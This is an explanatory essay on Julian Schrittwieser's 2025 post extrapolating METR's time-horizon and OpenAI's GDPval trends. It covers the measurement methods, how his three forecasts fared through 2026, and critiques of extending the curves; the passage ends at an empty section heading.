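# Julian Schrittwieser's "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" and the dispute over extrapolating AI trends

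## What the post argues and the two measurements it uses

"Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" is a short blog post about how to forecast progress in artificial intelligence. Julian Schrittwieser published it on his personal site on 27 September 2025, when many commentators were calling AI a bubble and suggesting that its progress had stalled. He thinks two sets of measurements suggest otherwise, and that it is sensible to extrapolate from them, which means forecasting by extending a measured past trend forward at the same rate. In an exponential trend, a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, so something that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold in one year and about elevenfold in two. Schrittwieser's extrapolation gives three forecasts with dates, so people can check them.

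Schrittwieser spent ten years at Google DeepMind, where he worked on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. He also led the work on its successor, MuZero, which mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020). In late 2024 he moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic sells access to those models and raises money on the expectation that they will keep improving, so it has an obvious interest in the dispute. Schrittwieser also sees work that outsiders do not. When he shared the post on X, he wrote that, as a researcher at a frontier lab, he was often surprised by how little public discussion reflected current progress. The evidence in his post, though, is public and comes from an independent evaluator and a competitor.

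### The Covid-19 comparison and two mistaken inferences

Schrittwieser begins by recalling the first weeks of the pandemic, when anyone who extended the exponential trend could see roughly how large the outbreak would be and when it would arrive. He says politicians, journalists and most commentators still kept "treating it as a remote possibility or a localized phenomenon" (quoted in PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*). When a quantity doubles at a steady pace, most of the absolute growth comes in the last few doublings, so a person who judges by the current level will find it unimpressive until quite late. The comparison describes how people tend to react to exponential growth, but it isn't evidence that AI is growing exponentially, so he also needs the measurements.

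Schrittwieser sees two errors in the discussion of AI. Some people notice that a model can write programs and design websites but still makes mistakes or goes in the wrong direction, and they conclude that AI will never do such work at a human level, or will have only a minor impact. He replies that these same abilities were science fiction a few years earlier. Other people chat with two consecutive model releases, notice little difference, and conclude that progress has plateaued.

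METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the study he relies on, gives the sceptics more support on the first error than he does. METR judged that the best models of early 2025 could do some tasks that take experts hours, but were reliable only on tasks of up to a few minutes. Somebody who gave such a model a day's work and saw it fail was right about the failure, but a single trial cannot show how long such failures will continue. The second error is partly one of arithmetic. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every seven months, two models released two months apart differ by only about 22% on that measure, and few people would notice the difference in conversation.

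### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Its central measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which an AI is predicted to succeed 50% of the time, unless another rate is given. Task length is the time a human expert needs to complete the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure.

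They assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically. The shortest take a person a second or so and the longest about 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, the programmer writes a script that converts data from one format to another and has to infer the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to speed up a trading simulator by writing custom code for graphics chips.

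The researchers then timed professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They gave most of them the same working environment as the AI agents and paid bonuses for finishing quickly. METR staff timed the very short tasks themselves. In all, the researchers collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For most tasks the length, *t*, is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that limits the influence of one very slow worker. The researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks for which they had no usable timings.

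Next they ran 13 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on the tasks, with about eight attempts per task for each model. They counted every attempt as a success or a failure, and where a task had a continuous score they set the pass mark at human performance. To each model's results they fitted a success curve, which gives the model's chance of success as tasks get longer:

P = σ(β(log h − log t))

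Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The task length *t* is known, and the fit finds *h* and β for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and P is one half for any β, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks grow longer.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, Kwa and colleagues give a horizon of around 50 minutes in their abstract and 59 minutes in their detailed results. Its horizon at 80% success was about 15 minutes. Horizons of 59 and 15 minutes imply a β of about 1 (with natural logarithms), so the odds of success are roughly *h* divided by *t*. The model would have about one chance in three on a two-hour task and one in nine on an eight-hour task.

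In the last step, the researchers plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and this one had a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same pace, every 213 days. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any one model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises all the horizons together. In episode 47 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research, David Rein of METR called the trend "extremely robust".

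METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new estimates, that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person. People often mistake it for the length of time an AI can run unattended, but an AI agent that succeeds at a two-hour task typically finishes several times faster than a person. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire, rather than an employee who knows the code. An AI with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

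Schrittwieser adds a small check of METR's March trend. When he wrote, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was seven months old, exactly one doubling time, so the trend implied that the best models should by then manage tasks of about two hours. METR had since added Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 to its chart, and GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes, slightly above the trend line. The test was fair because METR had published the trend before those models existed, but it covered only one doubling, on the same kind of task.

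### GDPval and the look of a plateau

He himself raises the objection that a trend in coding tasks may be a poor guide to the rest of the economy, because engineers at AI labs know software work better than any other kind and may have tuned their models to it. He turns to GDPval for broader evidence, a test OpenAI had released two days before his post. In it, professionals compare AI and human work products from 44 occupations without knowing which is which.

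*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within them, it covers the occupations that account for the most total pay, provided that at least 60% of the work is digital. These include lawyers, software developers, nurses, concierges and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks, at least 30 per occupation, based on work they had produced. Each task is a request, usually with reference files, for a finished product such as a legal brief, a slide deck or a nursing care plan. An expert takes seven hours on average to complete one.

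Another professional from the same occupation grades the work by reading the request and files, then ranking two or more unlabelled products. One comparison takes over an hour, so the published scores come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation, rather than the full 1,320. Each model made three attempts at each task, and three graders judged each attempt. The blinding was imperfect because graders could sometimes guess the source from the style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

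A model's score is the share of comparisons in which graders rated its work as good as or better than the human's. Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6%, and GPT-5 scored roughly 40%. Schrittwieser describes Claude as almost matching industry experts, which is fair but slightly generous because ties count in the model's favour. Even at 50%, graders would prefer the human's work more often than the model's.

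In OpenAI's chart of its own models, scores appear to level off with GPT-5. Schrittwieser thinks this is probably because GPT-5 is a very consumer-focused product. Claude Opus 4.1, released two days earlier, scored well above GPT-5 and ahead of the trend in OpenAI's chart. Schrittwieser also praises OpenAI for publishing a test that a rival's model won.

The point about Claude is a good answer to anyone who thinks the whole field had stalled, because that question depends on the best score at the time. It is weaker as an account of GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge* (2025) reports that GPT-5 led on plain-text tasks, with a win rate of 22% to Claude's 14%,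 but Claude reached 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and its win rate rose by about five percentage points when the OpenAI team added instructions to check its layouts and made some improvements to the software around the model. This looks like a fixable weakness in presentation, which supports Schrittwieser's case against a ceiling but not his guess about consumers.

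A larger problem with Schrittwieser's use of GDPval is that he calls its trend similar to METR's, which is exponential. In *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI describes the rise from GPT-4o in spring 2024 to GPT-5 in summer 2025 as a clear linear trend, and Patwardhan and colleagues call it roughly linear. A score capped at 100% also cannot grow exponentially for long. So GDPval supports the view that progress extends well beyond software, though it covers little more than a year, and the evidence for exponential growth comes from METR's tasks alone.

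### The three forecasts

From these two trends Schrittwieser concludes that it would be extremely surprising if improvement suddenly stopped. Even a relatively conservative extrapolation, he writes, makes 2026 a pivotal year for the spread of AI through the economy. He predicts that:

- by mid-2026, models will be able to "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)";
- before the end of 2026, at least one model will "match the performance of human experts across many industries";
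- by the end of 2027, models will "frequently outperform experts on many tasks".

The first forecast, that models will reach eight hours by the middle of 2026, comes from METR's trend. Going from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to eight hours takes about 1.8 doublings. At 212 days each, starting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, models would reach eight hours in late August 2026. Reaching it by the middle of the year would require a doubling time closer to six months, so calling the forecast "relatively conservative" is a slight stretch by the long-run trend. The description is fair by the faster pace that Kwa and colleagues measured among models from 2024 alone, about 104 days per doubling, which would put the date in February 2026. At either pace, the forecast extends the trend by fewer than two doublings. Kwa and colleagues assumed more than seven when they extended their own line to tasks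 that take a person a month, which they dated to between late 2028 and early 2031.

Schrittwieser words his forecast less carefully than he calculates it. "Autonomously work for full days" sounds like a claim about how long an AI can run by itself, which METR's horizon does not measure. He also gives no success rate. If he means 50%, as METR's main chart does, a model could meet the forecast and still fail half the time on day-long tasks. In the March 2025 study, the 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as the 50% ones. At that ratio, the model would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about an hour and a half.

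The second forecast relies on GDPval and doesn't require exponential growth, because the best model was already at 47.6% and scores were rising steadily. Matching experts on GDPval is a narrower achievement than matching them in their jobs, since its tasks are self-contained and fully specified. The third forecast is the hardest to prove wrong because "frequently" and "many tasks" are so vague.

On the MAD Podcast in October 2025, Schrittwieser gave a faster rate of progress than the seven-month doubling he used in the post. According to the transcript excerpts in Global Advisors' *Quote*, he said that the length of task a model could do completely on its own was doubling every three to four months, and that talk of an AI bubble seemed "very divorced from what was happening in frontier labs". The podcast rate is similar to METR's figure for the 2024 models. It amounts to an eightfold to sixteenfold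 increase each year, compared with a little more than threefold on METR's long-run trend.

Schrittwieser refers readers to two sources for a fuller picture of the future he has in mind: a report on AI in 2030 by the research group Epoch AI, and *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress. He also claims that extending straight lines on graphs is likely to give a better model of the future than most "experts" have, including those with real expertise in the field. His only evidence for this is the one doubling between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, and he doesn't compare forecasting records.

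## The case for extending measured trends, and how the forecasts have fared

Researchers in other fields have compared expert forecasts with simple extrapolation, and extrapolation has done well. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored predictions by 284 experts on politics and economics against crude rules, such as assuming that the recent rate of change would continue. He found no field in which the experts clearly beat the crude rules, and formal statistical models did better than both. This supports Schrittwieser's doubts about experts more than his method, because most of Tetlock's questions concerned things like economic growth and public spending, which do not double every few months. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher who also had little faith in expert judgement, advised forecasters in *Principles of Forecasting* (2001) to damp a trend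 when they are unsure of it, by extending it at a gradually falling rate.

### Covid-19 as an example for both sides

*Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, uses the same example as Schrittwieser, the early spread of COVID-19. A zeroth-order forecast assumes that tomorrow will look like today. A first-order forecast assumes that the recent rate of change will continue, which gives exponential growth when applied to the logarithm of a quantity. In February 2020 most people were in effect making a zeroth-order forecast about the world in general, though few would have said that case numbers were going to stay the same. A straight line through the logarithm of British cases at the end of that month would have been a much better guide to mid-March.

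The forecaster also has to choose the right quantity to extend. The number of free intensive-care beds was barely changing in late February, so extending that trend would have given no warning. AI forecasters face a similar choice, since time horizons grow exponentially while GDPval scores had risen in roughly a straight line when Schrittwieser wrote.

Covid-19 is also one of the chapter's examples of failed extrapolation. Cases were doubling about every 4.5 days in early 2020, and at that rate everyone in the world would have caught the virus within four months. Tesla's revenue grew by about 50% a year from 2015 to 2020, a pace that would make the company more than half of the US economy by 2035. The computing power behind the largest AI experiments grew about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018. That growth could have lasted only another six or seven years before a single experiment used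 up the world's hardware budget. A comparison of two record-holding models suggested that it had already slowed to about twofold a year by 2022. The chapter still argues that most people underestimate how long trends last, and that growth often slows instead of flattening out.

How far a trend is extended seems to matter a great deal. Doubling every 4.5 days for four months is about 27 doublings, and that forecast failed long before the four months were up. Schrittwieser extends METR's trend by fewer than two doublings.

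### Why a long trend is the default

The time horizon doubled about ten times between 2019 and early 2025, or once every 212 days. Forecasters like Schrittwieser assume by default that a trend this long will continue. On this view, they don't need a theory of how AI will improve, because whatever mixture of money, chips and ideas sustained the trend for six years will probably sustain it for another. Anyone who expects it to break should say why and when, beyond pointing out that no exponential lasts forever.

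METR makes a statistical version of this argument. An exponential curve fits its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR declines to fit an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. Without a slowdown in the data, tiny changes in the measurements would move the estimated ceiling enormously. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the data, but it also means that the data cannot rule out a slowdown in the near future. Evidence for one has to come from somewhere else, such as limits on spending.

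Several checks suggest that the trend is not just an artifact of one set of tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software, with doubling times of two to six months. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* shows that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max all reached their task lengths one to three months earlier than predicted by a trend line that doubles every seven months.

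Some people who expect a slowdown give a reason and a date. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, puts growth at about tenfold a year and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The reason is that companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries tasks and learns from its successes. A company can multiply this spending quickly when it is a small part of the computing budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The argument is sensible and the prediction is testable. METR's figures through November 2026 show no such slowdown, though the forecast also covers 2027.

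### The arithmetic of the eight-hour forecast

Let H₀ be the best horizon at a starting date T₀, and D the doubling time. If the trend continues, the horizon at a later date T is

H(T) = H₀ · 2^((T − T₀)/D)

and the wait until the horizon reaches some target H is D · log₂(H/H₀). For GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes and a target of eight hours, log₂(480/137) gives the 1.8 doublings. Because the wait is proportional to D, someone who halves the doubling time also halves the wait.

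Schrittwieser could have used a doubling time other than the long-run 212 days. METR's comparison across domains gave about four months for software since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expected about 170 days over the following two years.

The starting value turned out to be uncertain as well. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised version of its test, Time Horizon 1.1. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new version, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, or 3 hours 34 minutes, and only 1.2 doublings remained to eight hours. These are the dates at which each combination reaches eight hours, counting from GPT-5's release:

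| Doubling time | Basis | From 2 h 17 min | From 3 h 34 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days | Long-run trend, 2019 to early 2025 | Late August 2026 | April 2026 |
| 170 days | Greenblatt's forecast | Mid-June 2026 | February 2026 |
| 4 months | METR's rate for software since 2024 | Mid-March 2026 | December 2025 |
| 89 days | METR's revised rate for models since 2024 | Mid-January 2026 | November 2025 |

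If the extrapolation starts from METR's later estimate for GPT-5, even the slowest rate reaches eight hours before the middle of 2026. Revising that single starting value moved the date by more than four months.

The revision also shortened the doubling time for recent models, from 165 days to 131 for those released since 2023 and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. Over the whole period since 2019, METR still found a doubling time of about 196 days. The recent trend became steeper because some of the older estimates went down, including a 57% drop for one version of GPT-4, while GPT-5's went up by 55%. METR thinks the estimates probably changed because the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the new set better, but the choice of tasks clearly affects the measured pace.

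### The three forecasts in December 2026

Models passed eight hours about four months before the middle of 2026. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Between GPT-5's revised estimate and this one, the horizon doubled about every three and a half months. The lower end of the interval is below eight hours, so this result alone doesn't quite establish that the model had passed that mark. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes the evidence more concretely. METR then had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably.

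Later models leave less doubt. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. In November it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update found recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Starting from GPT-5's revised estimate, the seven-month trend would not have reached a 40-hour week until August 2027. The comparison is loose because METR changed the tasks again and estimated most of the human times, but these problems are unlikely to explain all of a fivefold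 margin over eight hours.

If Schrittwieser meant METR's usual 50% success rate, his forecast was right, and even too cautious. But it was wrong as a description of dependable work, because Opus 4.6's horizon at 80% success was only 1 hour 10 minutes, about a tenth of its 50% horizon.

Schrittwieser forecast that a model would match experts across many industries before the end of 2026. On GDPval, this happened within three months of his post. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported that graders rated the model's work as good as or better than the professional's in 70.9% of comparisons, about 30 points more than GPT-5, released four months earlier. The apparent levelling off in OpenAI's chart was therefore temporary, as Schrittwieser had thought.

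One reason to be careful with this result is that OpenAI both designed the test and made the model. Another is that an average over 44 occupations can hide some in which the model does badly. Still, the score is far enough above 50% that the forecast holds by the measure Schrittwieser chose.

His forecast for the end of 2027, that models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks, is still open. On a generous reading it has already come true, since a model that matches or beats a professional in 71% of comparisons presumably beats them in many. A stricter version would require outright wins in most comparisons and in most of the occupations. The forecast is worded so loosely that it will probably earn him little credit even if nobody disputes it.

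### Two forecasters who chose their own rates

Schrittwieser needed to assume only that progress would not suddenly stop. Predicting how fast it will continue is harder, and two experienced forecasters who tried have had to revise their answers.

Early in 2025, Greenblatt saw reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, especially on programming tasks that a computer can check. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and he thought this might produce eight-hour horizons by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the long run. But he suspected that the 2025 figure might reflect a single jump when OpenAI released o3. He therefore forecast a doubling time of 170 days for the next two years, which implied two-week horizons around the start of 2028.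 He also lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

Progress over the next year was faster than Greenblatt expected. He had given only about a one in four chance to models reaching 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, which would require an average doubling time of 96 days. METR's measured doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is closer to that than to 170 days. His original idea about reinforcement learning may have been roughly right but about six months early, since models reached eight hours in February 2026. If so, his revision was a reasonable response to the data he had, but in the wrong direction.

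Some more aggressive forecasts were too high. When tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's results in *tdko's Shortform*, another user pointed out that its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. The scenario *AI 2027* included a faster-than-exponential curve that reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter couldn't see how any model would make that jump in the remaining months, and the best 80% horizon among that year's models turned out to be about an hour.

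Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, erred in the other direction. In January 2026 the best model on METR's chart was Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. On the long-run trend, the best horizon would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra thought the recent pace might be faster, so she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she no longer believed that models would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by then, if it could still be measured.

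Her January forecast looks better than she feared. November's result of about a working week, or 40 hours, was at her 80th percentile, so it was high but within the range she had thought plausible. It was more than twice what the long-run trend implied, and closer to her median than to that trend. Her March guess could still prove right, although the best published result was still well short of 100 hours. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December takes just over three doublings, at about three and a half months each, almost exactly the rate in METR's November update.

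Cotra also doubts that the measure will mean much at that length. A team can divide most month-long software projects into smaller pieces, which it can't sensibly do with the debugging of one failing test. If long tasks generally divide this way, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of almost any size, with some managing the others. She thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a long project benefit from understanding all of it. But if it works even fairly well, a forecast based on ever longer horizons would understate what the models can do.

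By November she was considering a much larger break from the trend. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra discusses METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous year. METR measured this with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR attributes most of the continuing speed-up to AI doing research work. Computing power also contributes to progress, so Cotra estimates that algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes experiments and researchers' labour. If the two are about equally important, labour must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.

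Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This meets the demand for a reason and a date for a break in the trend, but the break is upwards. It is also a much riskier extrapolation than Schrittwieser's. He extended a growth rate that had held for about ten doublings, whereas this one extends a change in the growth rate that METR has measured once, at one company, and METR's published report omits most of the evidence that its investigators found most informative.

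## Whether the curve will continue and how well it is measured

When Schrittwieser's post came out, some readers objected that Covid-19, his own example, did not keep spreading exponentially. One said that people in the 1970s probably expected airliners to keep getting faster, and that many technologies turn out to follow an S-curve. Schrittwieser's defenders asked why AI progress should slow down now in particular.

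### Telling an exponential from an S-curve

The simplest S-curve for the time horizon H is

H(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when the horizon reaches half the ceiling, and r is the early growth rate. At any moment the horizon grows at a rate of r(1 − H/L). Suppose the ceiling is 100 hours. At GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, growth is only about 2% slower than on a pure exponential. It is 12% slower at 12 hours and 40% slower at 40 hours.

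In September 2025 nobody could have detected a 2% difference, because METR's horizon estimates were uncertain by about a factor of two. By November 2026 a ceiling as low as 100 hours looked unlikely, because the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months. But a ceiling of 1,000 hours, or about six months of work, would have slowed growth by only 4% at that point. METR doesn't try to estimate a ceiling because one that high would not show up in the data.

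Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to METR's data: an exponential, an S-curve and two curves that allow for faster-than-exponential growth. All four fitted about equally well. The average date for reaching a one-month horizon was September 2028 on the exponential and November 2027 on the fastest curve. Models almost never reached a one-month horizon on the S-curve. A METR researcher replied that the shapes other than the exponential would probably fit badly if Moss included older models, back to 2019. Moss added them, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

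At the pace METR measured in November 2026, models would go from tasks that take people a working week to tasks that take a working month by about mid-2027. This is earlier than any of Moss's average dates and so counts somewhat against the S-curve, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander restarted this argument by appealing to Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its simplest form, the rule gives a trend that is *a* years old a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*) of lasting at least *b* more years. METR's trend was about six and a half years old when Schrittwieser wrote, so the rule gave it roughly a 90% chance of lasting until mid-2026 and a 75% chance of lasting until the end of 2027. But the rule only makes sense for a forecaster who knows nothing else. It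 would give a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180. To do better, a forecaster has to look at what drives the trend.

### What could change the rate

METR's chart plots time horizons against models' release dates, but the passing of time doesn't improve a model. METR doesn't use the dates when it estimates horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the exponential growth as "entirely empirical", meaning that it appears only when someone plots the horizons against the dates. Anyone who extends the line therefore assumes that companies will keep adding chips, data and research at roughly the past rate.

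In September 2025, some of Schrittwieser's readers suggested that progress could slow because companies had already trained their models on nearly all the useful text on the internet. Others answered that companies were finding new material, such as synthetic coding and mathematics problems, textbooks written by paid experts, and records of users' conversations. Horizons grew faster over the next year, so a shortage of text evidently did not slow them then.

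The argument that companies can't keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly is better, because it also explains why growth was fast in the first place. *METR Time Horizons* makes that argument and adds a later limit, which is that computing power had historically grown three- to fourfold a year, and continuing at that rate after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. One reader of the post thought the slowdown had already begun, because the 80% horizons seemed to have returned to their older, slower growth after OpenAI released o3. The 80% horizons are weak evidence for this, given the disagreements over measurement, but the reader's point was a reasonable warning against relying on the 50% horizons alone.

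A speed-up could come from AI systems that do AI research. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Cotra's calculation about superintelligence relies on. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

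On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had since March 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR settled on about two, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

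METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from properly checking this estimate, and METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Still, he considers the finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

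Some separate evidence suggests that AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Because coding is only part of research, this does not mean that they did eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), first author on METR's original study, applied several standard economic models to this figure, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

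Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the speed-up but disputes the 80%. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more of it. He uses a model by Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

With these exponents, doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. Once Tadepalli counts the extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli means the compute that researchers use for experiments.

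This matters for forecasting because a company can run many more copies of an AI researcher fairly easily, but experiments need chips and money. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration is less likely to reinforce itself. It could still continue through 2027, the last year Schrittwieser forecasts, if Anthropic keeps buying chips fast enough.

### Whether the vertical axis has equal units

The second objection would apply even if METR's line continued forever. Gregory Lewis, whose August 2026 essay Nguyen and Fithian cite among the critiques of METR's chart, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether going from a time horizon of one hour to two is the same improvement as going from 10 hours to 11, or from 10 to 20. So he thinks it makes little sense to ask whether capability itself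 is growing exponentially.

Lewis's main example is the contrast between two popular charts. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, AI has improved along a fairly steady line. On METR's chart with an ordinary scale, the horizon stays near zero for years and then shoots upwards. He says that the two are essentially the same picture, and the formulas make it easy to see why. Epoch models a benchmark score as

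score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. METR's success curve has the same form, with log *h* in place of C and log *t* in place of D. If C rises by the same amount every year, *h* multiplies by the same factor every year, so one chart has a straight line and the other an exponential.

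Lewis suspects that the exponential arises largely because the time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty. A child can work out a multiplication in seconds but would need years of study to answer a doctoral exam question, yet few people would call a doctoral student millions of times better at mathematics. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's at 719. Measuring capability in hours therefore also leads to the odd conclusion that this one version update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

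This seems to me a fair criticism of the phrase "exponential progress", and it weakens the comparison with Covid-19. Cases have equal units, because a thousand more patients need a thousand more beds whether the total is small or large. But Schrittwieser's eight-hour forecast doesn't need equal units, because he is predicting when models will pass a certain mark. METR can check that without knowing how much more capable the models have become.

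Lewis also questions the acceleration that both charts show from 2024. METR's shortest tasks come from a separate set of very simple actions, and its longer tasks may separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. If so, steady progress would look faster once models moved on to the longer tasks. The same may be true of Epoch's index, because the benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. He admits that the evidence is far from conclusive. Even if he is right, the faster pace is probably better for forecasting METR's results, since the best models are already past the very short tasks.

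METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated the shape of the relationship from the data, requiring only that longer tasks never become easier on average. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a 20-minute task was hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

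To check that they weren't just fitting noise, they repeatedly hid about a fifth of the task families, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the hidden results. Their two statistical models did better than METR's approach on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement was on GPT-4-era AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The methods nearly agreed on the strongest AI models.

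Schrittwieser's forecast holds up fairly well against this analysis. He extended the trend from about two hours to eight, where the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to a straight line, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They are more worried about longer horizons. None of the tasks they analysed takes a person more than about 30 hours. Beyond that, difficulty could again rise unusually slowly or quickly, and a forecast of month-long horizons has to assume that it won't.

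### How precise the horizons are

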